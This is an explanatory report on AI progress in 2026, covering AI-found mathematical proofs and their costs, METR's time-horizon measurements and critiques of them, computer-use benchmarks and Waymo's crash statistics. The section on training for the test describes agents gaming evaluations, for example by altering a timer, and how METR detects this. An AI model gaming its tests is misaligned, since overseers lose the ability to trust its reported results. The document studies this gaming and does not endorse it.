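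*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Ramos and colleagues verified the map in the proof checker Isabelle, and other people published Lean checks the same day. Mathematicians worked out the geometric explanation afterwards. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

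### The permanent and the determinant

The third case is a proof that no fast method exists. In the 3×3 grid with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, there are six ways to choose three numbers, one from each row and each column. The permanent is the sum of the products of these six choices. The determinant adds three of the products and subtracts the other three. Gil (2026) calculates in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* that this grid has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

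A 20×20 grid has about 2.4e18 such products. A program can compute the determinant in a few thousand steps, because the minus signs let it simplify the grid first. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists for programs that only add and multiply. The conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP. VP is the class of polynomials that such programs can compute in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n, and VNP includes all of VP as well as the permanent.

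Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026 and OpenAI released its own later that day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two. In Anthropic's version, the number of steps is at least:

2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), for some constant c > 0

Any fixed power nᵏ equals 2 to the power k log n, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for every k. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, far more than the proofs show are necessary. The proofs were still a big advance. An AI result from earlier in 2026, which Aaronson mentions in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, showed only that the permanent needs about n² log log n steps, barely more than it takes to read the grid.

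In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases. It uses an argument about the rank of matrices for one and diagonalisation, an old technique that constructs something different from every item on a list, for the other. The proof uses essentially none of geometric complexity theory, a research programme that mathematicians had developed with this question as its first target.

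Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal version of Claude found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. People contributed less to this proof than to that of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude had proved three days earlier.

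The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about a million. Alpöge started with an easier version of the question, then directed the search towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a key suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day. The proof establishes that the hypothesis is true but does little to help mathematicians understand why.

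### What the proofs cost

The most complete compute figures are for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion allow speeds to grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that they do. About 10,000 copies of an internal model worked in parallel and exchanged 2.7 million messages. They reached the result about 88 hours after the project began, having written about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million per copy. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof.

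In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) priced the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used on all the problems in the project at $15 million, based on the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at that rate. This fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

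Most of the October results took far less. They used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, counting the failures brings the cost of each of the 372 results on open problems to about $1,000 to $11,000, which is at most about a month of a mathematician's pay.

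Converting tokens to FLOP takes some guesswork, because OpenAI does not publish the size of its models. The table assumes 1e11 FLOP per token, the same as for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A larger model would need more per token. The figures also leave out the compute for reading messages and documents.

| Result | Published run | Tokens written | Rough FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 10,000 agents, 88 hours | 130 billion | 1e22 |
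| Euler equations (fluids without viscosity) | Nearly 100 agents, 50 hours | Not published | 7e19, at the same writing speed |
| Average October result | 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro | 1 to 20 million (estimate) | 1e17 to 2e18 |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Found on the third day | Not published | Unknown |
| Unit distance, Jacobian, VP ≠ VNP, Riemann | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in November 2026 with an Anthropic model. The length of the run comes from The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. OpenAI tested how often its models could solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of inference compute, but its written account gives no token count or cost. Anthropic has published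 no compute figures for its three results in the table. Neither company has disclosed the training compute of the models involved.

At 1e15 FLOP/s, a human brain would take just under four months to do 1e22 FLOP, and between two minutes and half an hour to do the computation for an average October result. Even the Navier–Stokes run used less compute than training OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, which took 7e22 FLOP. Once trained, however, OpenAI Five could play a whole game using 3e13 FLOP, while proving another theorem requires a new search.

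### Where more compute has not been enough

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent families of solutions in fractions, and high ranks are extremely rare. The record stood at 29 until August 2026, when Alpöge and Ava Howell, an engineer, announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat the old record in days. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, people have since searched about 1e19 curves and found three of rank at least 32.

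All the new curves come from a technique that Noam Elkies developed in 2006, which searches a carefully chosen surface. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has found several more surfaces that work. But nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and the mathematicians in the search see no sign of an idea for settling the question, from people or AI. Checking trillions more curves could raise the record but could never prove that no higher rank exists. The Jacobian counterexample shows that AI can do more than search a list of candidates, so the rank problem is evidence of a limit on this question, not on AI mathematics in general.

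The most prominent open problem is P versus NP, which is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that he expects no proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. A proof that P and NP differ would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, and he sees no good way to do that. VP ≠ VNP does not provide one, because it covers only programs that add and multiply, which may be much weaker than ordinary computers. A reader commented on the post that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, and that many problems once looked just as hopeless.

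Recent predictions about what is provable have done badly. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain problems must take to solve (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). In November it proved the exact exponent for the fastest way to multiply matrices. Aaronson wrote the next day that he had never expected a proof of that kind to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Fortnow's technical point still stands, since neither result provides a method for settling P versus NP, but it does not justify a forecast that covers a lifetime.

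People also chose the questions. Erdős, Valiant and Riemann posed theirs decades or centuries ago, and Mathew prompted the work on the Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes project after its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The staff told some groups of agents to look for a proof and others to look for a disproof. When the agents solved the related problem for the Euler equations, the staff moved more of them to Navier–Stokes. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass useful ideas between groups. The agents chose their own intermediate steps. Aaronson also describes a new algorithm for connecting the points of a network at the lowest total cost. GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas, and three computer scientists verified and simplified them.

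None of these projects tested whether a model can pick a good new question, which is part of what researchers call research taste. Reinforcement learning would have difficulty teaching this skill the way it teaches proof. Lean can confirm within hours that a theorem is true, but the value of Erdős's question became clear only through other mathematicians' work on it over the following decades.

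## Software engineering, measured by task length

A program's tests usually run in seconds or minutes, so many software tasks are nearly as easy to check as a proof in Lean. But software has no world champion for AI to beat and no list of famous open problems for it to solve, so METR measures AI agents by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks they complete. On this measure, the best models went from about four minutes in 2023 to about five hours at the end of 2025. According to press accounts of METR's 20 November 2026 update, they had reached about a working week.

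### How METR finds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, which starts with timing people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The tasks range from looking up a fact to training a classifier, and a program scores each result.

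About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time and uses an expert's estimate.

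METR then connects the AI model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages the exchange between them. After adjusting the scaffold on a few practice tasks, METR runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, or about 1,000 runs per model, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR corrects those scores before the analysis.

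The result is a list of successes and failures, with the human time of each task beside them. METR fits a logistic curve to this list:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes and p is the chance that the agent succeeds. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Fitting the curve to each model's results gives that model's α and β. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Each task in a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that one kind of problem does not dominate the fit.

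METR originally measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

- At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so α = β × log₂(137) = 7.10β.
- At 80% the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.39, so 1.39 = 7.10β − β × log₂(25) = 2.45β.
- This gives β ≈ 0.565 and α ≈ 4.0.

Each doubling of a task's length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. The curve gives these chances:

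| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

GPT-5's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio for other models. The curve would put the 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

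When a model has a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length, its results on most of the individual tasks are more predictable than a coin toss. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent.

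Retrying helps less with software than the formula for independent proof attempts suggests. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. But if the agent always fails on a third of the tasks, retrying can't raise its success rate above 67%.

### From minutes to a working week

The March 2025 paper used 170 tasks and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a factor of about 3.3 a year. In 2024 it appeared to double faster, every three to five months, but that estimate relied on six data points. The paper's later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

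METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, raised the number of tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The new tasks changed the estimates for older models. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for recent models made the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so part of the change in the trend comes from the test.

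| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

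METR computes the ranges by refitting the curve to many random resamples of the tasks and runs. The ranges are wider for stronger models because these models fail on few of the tasks, which leaves little data to locate the task length at which success drops to half. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, but by early March considered that much too low.

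On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. None of those tasks takes a person more than 30 hours.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

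The press got these two figures second-hand, but they fit the earlier measurements. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year. At that rate, Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would grow to about 45 hours by early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The starting point could be wrong by a factor of two or more, so the match is only a rough check.

### Few long tasks, and fewer that anyone has timed

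The data are weakest for long tasks. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) names the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any statistical choice. With only about 230 tasks covering lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, the result depends heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at each length.

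*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that METR's two public data releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so the January suite is not an independent check of the first suite.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times affect METR's time horizons. METR treats each time as exact, even if it comes from a few attempts or a guess. Allowing for error in the times widened the uncertainty ranges around the horizons by 14%. Also counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because when some professionals fail a task, the times of those who succeed understate its difficulty. If all the times were off in the same direction by as much as two people typically differ, every horizon would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

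The doubling time moved by less than 10% in all of these tests. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the line without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length. This could have happened if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, whose times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

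Other evidence of progress on long tasks does not depend on the fitted curve. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Outside the suite, agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, and have moved a very large game to a new platform, projects that would each take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws, and all three projects had unusually precise specifications, but the agents did better than their measured horizons would suggest. The evidence for rapid growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon above a day.

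### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a scoring program, and most paid programming has neither. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did much worse on less structured tasks. METR replies that how long a task agents can complete is a separate question from how fast that length is growing. When METR measured horizons in other fields, it found similar exponential growth, though the horizons differed widely.

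*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes both the level and the trend of METR's time horizons, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. No one has measured METR horizons for all the models involved, so Naam estimates them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026. The companies' internal figures are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Even when Naam compares the same models, the estimates are 33 and 41 times too long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend.

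The gap is large and hard to dismiss, but some of it may come from the 80% threshold. Some workplace requests are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or two instructions contradict each other. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the GPT-5 curve above, that would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison.

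The horizon inside OpenAI may also have grown slowly because people who saw an agent handle easy work started giving it harder work of the same length. The horizon can then stay flat while the agent improves. The workplace figures are still a better guide for a company deciding how much work to hand over, because METR's horizon is closer to what an agent can do once someone has prepared the work with clear instructions and a test.

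### Training for the test, and cheating on it

A developer could also raise a model's horizon by training it on tasks like METR's, as *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) explains. Most of the tasks between one minute and 16 hours come from a collection called HCAST, and the HCAST paper describes each of them. In the original suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never succeeded on tasks of two to four hours, but there were only six, and most were cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspects that Anthropic had limited cybersecurity training because of the risk of misuse. Training on such contests could raise a model's horizon a lot with little improvement in ordinary programming.

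METR keeps some of its tasks private and requires the companies that run open models for it not to retain any data. This makes it harder for a model to memorise the answers, but developers can still train models on similar contests. The larger suite reduces the effect of any six tasks, and practice on cybersecurity puzzles does not easily explain the browser and the compiler. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with automatic scoring, so models have probably improved faster on tasks like METR's than on programming in general, even if no developer was trying to improve its position on the chart. The update's open-ended tasks, which depend more on judgment, partly test this, and models did worse on them.

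Agents can also get high scores by cheating instead of doing the task. For example, an agent told to make a program faster could alter the timer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find cheating in the records of runs, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR settles their scores. It also repaired or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on when it built the January suite.

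This review matters most for long tasks. Each model has 186 runs on tasks of eight hours or more (31 tasks, six runs each), so a dozen wrongly scored runs would change its success rate on them by more than six percentage points. The measured horizon will be too high if reviewers miss some cheating, and too low if they fail a run in which the agent cheated but could have done the task honestly. The published ranges cover random variation in tasks and runs, but not these scoring mistakes.

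### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR fits its curve on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with item-response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to estimate question difficulty and student ability from the same answers. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models, then compared these difficulties with the human times.

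Over most of the range, tasks got steadily harder for AI as the time they take people increased, but difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. Models with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons have similar chances of success at every task length.

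Nguyen and Fithian's curve, which bends to follow the flat stretch, also predicts results better. They fitted both curves to part of the data and tested them on the rest. Theirs had the better average on all 12 measures, with most of the gain among models whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two curves are nearly the same.

The finding therefore mainly affects how to interpret progress between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025, when the best horizons passed through the flat stretch. Some of the apparent leap from 3.5 minutes to an hour came from tasks that were about equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also scored each model's ability without using human task times, and the rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly.

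The warning about longer tasks matters more for the latest results. Nobody knows whether the steady relationship between task length and difficulty continues past 30 hours. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for AI, horizons could jump from a week to a month with little real progress. If difficulty climbs steeply instead, horizons could stall while models continue to improve. METR's November update moves into this range, where most human times are estimates.

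### What the compute buys

Models trained with more compute have longer horizons. By an informal estimate, models trained with ten times the compute can complete tasks about five times as long. The connection is loose because newer models also have better algorithms and more reinforcement learning, and the estimate cannot separate those effects from that of compute.

The recent growth rate suggests that the other effects are large. If task length grows five times for every tenfold increase in compute, the original trend of 3.3 times a year would require training compute to grow about 5.5 times a year, and the current trend of ten times a year would require 27 times. A LessWrong post on the January figures, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, links the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share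 of compute spending. Developers can multiply a small reinforcement learning budget quickly, but once it makes up much of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total. If the reported doubling time of 3.6 months is right, the slowdown had not begun by November 2026.

Running an agent costs little compared with a programmer's wage. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written after early tests that used more than 20 billion tokens, described the model as an AI engineer that companies can hire for less than $6 an hour. At the public rate that Willison used to price the Navier–Stokes project, about $50 per million tokens, $6 pays for at most 120,000 tokens of writing. At the 1e11 FLOP per token assumed earlier, writing them takes about 1e16 FLOP, or about 12 seconds of a human brain's computation. An agent that reads a lot of code would need more, but even a hundred times as much would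 be less than the brain uses in an hour.

The price of a run leaves out the time someone spends checking it. Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour, and a company gives each task to an agent first and to the programmer only if the agent fails. If the task would take the programmer T hours and the agent succeeds with probability p, trying the agent first saves money on average when:

cost of the run + cost of checking < p × $100 × T

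For a five-hour task with a 50% chance of success, the right-hand side is $250. Running the agent for two hours at $6 an hour and checking its work for an hour costs $112, so the company saves $138 on average. For a 25-minute task with an 80% chance of success, the right-hand side is only $33, and 20 minutes of checking costs that much by itself. In both cases checking costs far more than running the agent, so good automatic tests can save a company more than a cheaper model can.

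The calculation also assumes that an hour of running costs the same on long tasks as on short ones. The philosopher Toby Ord examined METR's data and found moderate evidence that costs are rising exponentially along with the horizons, even per hour of human work replaced, and that some models' hourly costs had come close to a person's. His evidence predates the latest models. Latent.Space's figure is much lower, but the two measure different things, because an agent's hourly running cost can stay low while the agent needs more hours or attempts to finish a long task.

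An agent's costs can grow faster than the length of its task. A longer run produces a longer record, and attention takes more compute for each new token as the record grows. An agent that makes a mistake on the third day may also have to redo everything that followed. Suppose the cost grew with the square of the task's length, and a one-hour task cost $2. A 40-hour task would then cost $3,200, or $80 per hour of human work, compared with $4,000, or $100 per hour, for the programmer. At 50 hours both would cost $5,000, so the agent would save no money even if it succeeded every time.

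METR's chart cannot show where that point lies for real models. METR limits the tokens an agent can use but checks afterwards whether the limit was high enough, because it wants to measure what a model can do. A horizon of one working week therefore means that an agent with enough tokens finishes half of the tasks that take a person a week. Those tokens may cost far less than a week's wages or nearly as much.

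## Screen use, driving and video

Almost everything in METR's software tasks is text, which suits a language model. Much other work requires vision, such as finding a button on a screen or spotting a cyclist in traffic. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, compared nine benchmarks to test whether horizons grow as fast outside software. In science questions, contest mathematics and coding, the best models had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. In screen use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon of Tesla's driving system, Full Self-Driving, doubled only about 0.6 times a year.

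A thousandfold improvement takes ten doublings, which is a little over three years at one doubling every four months and almost 17 years at Tesla's rate.

### Horizons from published scores

METR ran almost no new tests for this study. For most benchmarks, only one overall percentage is published for each model, so METR could not fit a curve to results on individual tasks. Instead, it took the slope of the curve from its software data (β ≈ 0.6) and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. For example, if every task in a benchmark takes a person 10 minutes and a model gets 80% right, the odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and 1.39 / 0.6 is 2.3 doublings, so the horizon is about 50 minutes. On METR's own software tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method and always within a factor of two. It is less reliable when the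 horizon is much shorter or longer than the actual tasks.

The human times are rough estimates. For one set of contest problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, METR lengthened the times from recorded demonstrations because people completed only 72% of the tasks.

Driving needed a different method, since a drive has no natural score. METR used the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the system stops driving and the person takes over. The data came from a website that combines surveys with records from two apps, and METR converted miles to minutes by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If disengagements come at a constant rate and are m minutes apart on average, then:

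chance of driving t minutes without one = e^(−t/m)

The chance falls to one half when t is 0.69 times m, so a car that averages an hour between disengagements has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes. Drivers may use the system mainly where they expect it to work well, which would make these horizons too long.

### Why an hour of video is not an hour of work

A time horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder for AI. This tends to be true when a longer task has more steps that all have to go right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 74% of tasks with 30 steps, but only 5% of tasks with 300.

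Accuracy on questions about videos falls slowly as the videos get longer. In METR's data, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from this decline, METR estimated that the score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That figure is not a useful measure of the model's time horizon, because a typical question depends on a few moments in the video, however long it is, and a person with a video player can skip to them.

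Irrelevant footage could have explained this result, so METR also ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on a benchmark of 3,000 questions that records how much of each video matters to the answer. The success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant length, but the data were also consistent with no effect. METR did not time people on these questions, so the study does not show when AI reaches human level in video.

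A video's length still affects the compute needed. If a model processes one frame a second and turns each into 250 tokens, an hour of video becomes 900,000 tokens, which take about 9e16 FLOP at the rate assumed for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A two-minute clip takes a thirtieth of that, even if the question about it is just as hard.

Price can also fail as a measure of difficulty. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, it did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do a job. Task length sometimes predicts failure but may not cause it. METR suspects that the hard problems in one coding benchmark are harder than the easy ones in ways other than taking longer.

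### Short screen tasks, and long ones

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent 369 tasks on a real desktop with ordinary programs, and a script checks the result of each. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best model at launch completed 12.24%. Early agents often planned correctly but clicked in the wrong place, and more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures included inaccurate clicks. METR doubted that clicking explained the whole lag, because agents were also weak on WebArena, a set of website tasks in which they can read the page's structure as text.

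In May 2025 the best OSWorld score was a little over 40%. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, estimated that the median task takes a person about 112 seconds and expected scores above 85% by the end of that year. Progress was fast but somewhat slower than that. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, shows the first score above the human one in December 2025, when a system reached 72.6% by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. Single models passed the human score in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August. The comparison with people is inexact because the human score was measured before the benchmark's developers repaired faulty tasks in July 2025.

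Holo3-35B-A3B, a small model from the French company H Company, was among those that passed in April, with a score of 80.4%. The "A3B" in its name means that it activates about 3 billion parameters for each token, so a token takes about 6e9 FLOP, a sixteenth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs. Short screen tasks therefore need little inference compute once a developer has trained a model specifically for them.

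METR left open whether screen use would catch up with the faster domains or stagnate. Applying its shortcut to the newer scores gives a rough answer. The best single model on the leaderboard scored 43.9% in July 2025, which corresponds to a horizon of about 2 minutes. Fable 5's 86.0% corresponds to about 21 minutes. The horizon has therefore doubled roughly every three and a half months, about the same as the latest reported rate for software. Screen use is still far behind software, where agents now have horizons of about a working week.

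*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), a newer benchmark with much longer tasks, can be used to check this estimate. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on the short tasks, completed 20.6% of the long ones. The two scores give surprisingly similar horizons of about 17 and 20 minutes. They also fit the idea that the chances of success at each step multiply. The long tasks take agents roughly ten times as many steps as the short ones, and 0.835 to the tenth power is 16%, not far from the observed 20.6%.

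The match warrants limited confidence, because two slightly weaker models completed only 20 to 24% of the long benchmark's tasks of under 45 minutes, while the borrowed curve would predict closer to 40%. These tasks are hard for reasons besides their length.

One of the tasks is an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, match receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and find an employee's details in an earlier report. A new email can arrive during the work and change what the claim should include. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents handled individual clicks and commands well but lost track of instructions, missed new messages, guessed instead of asking and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from mistakes and repairing them. These are failures of strategic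 tracking, which better visual perception would not fix.

Scores on the long tasks depend on how evaluators treat partly completed work. The tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. According to Epoch AI, the strict score counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes, while the partial score averages the share of checkpoints that pass in each task. Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%, more than twice its strict score. The strict score is more relevant to an employer who needs a correct expense claim.

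Newer models have improved on both. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a subset of tasks that work offline, with each task taking about 40 minutes. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. According to Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a strict score of 41.7%, though Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. Taken at face value, that score would mean a horizon of about an hour, or a fortieth of a working week.

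The cost per completed task is also falling. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or $350 per completed task. A system from the company Simular completed 28% of the tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or $56 per completed task. That equals a wage of $35 an hour for 1.6 hours of human work, excluding the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the best data on driving. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of people driving the same distance in the same areas.

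| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The reduction varies with the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. The drop was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, perhaps because even a careful driver can do little about a car approaching from behind.

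Waymo does the comparison itself, but outsiders can repeat it because it uses crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. The human crash rates come from police records. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that go unreported, and adjusts the human rates because its cars spend more time in some parts of each city than in others. It doesn't adjust for unreported serious crashes, which if anything favours the human drivers. The human figures leave out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

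Within those limits, AI drives more safely than people do. Whether Waymo has fully automated the taxi driver's work also depends on how often remote staff have to help a stuck car and what each ride costs, which crash rates don't measure.

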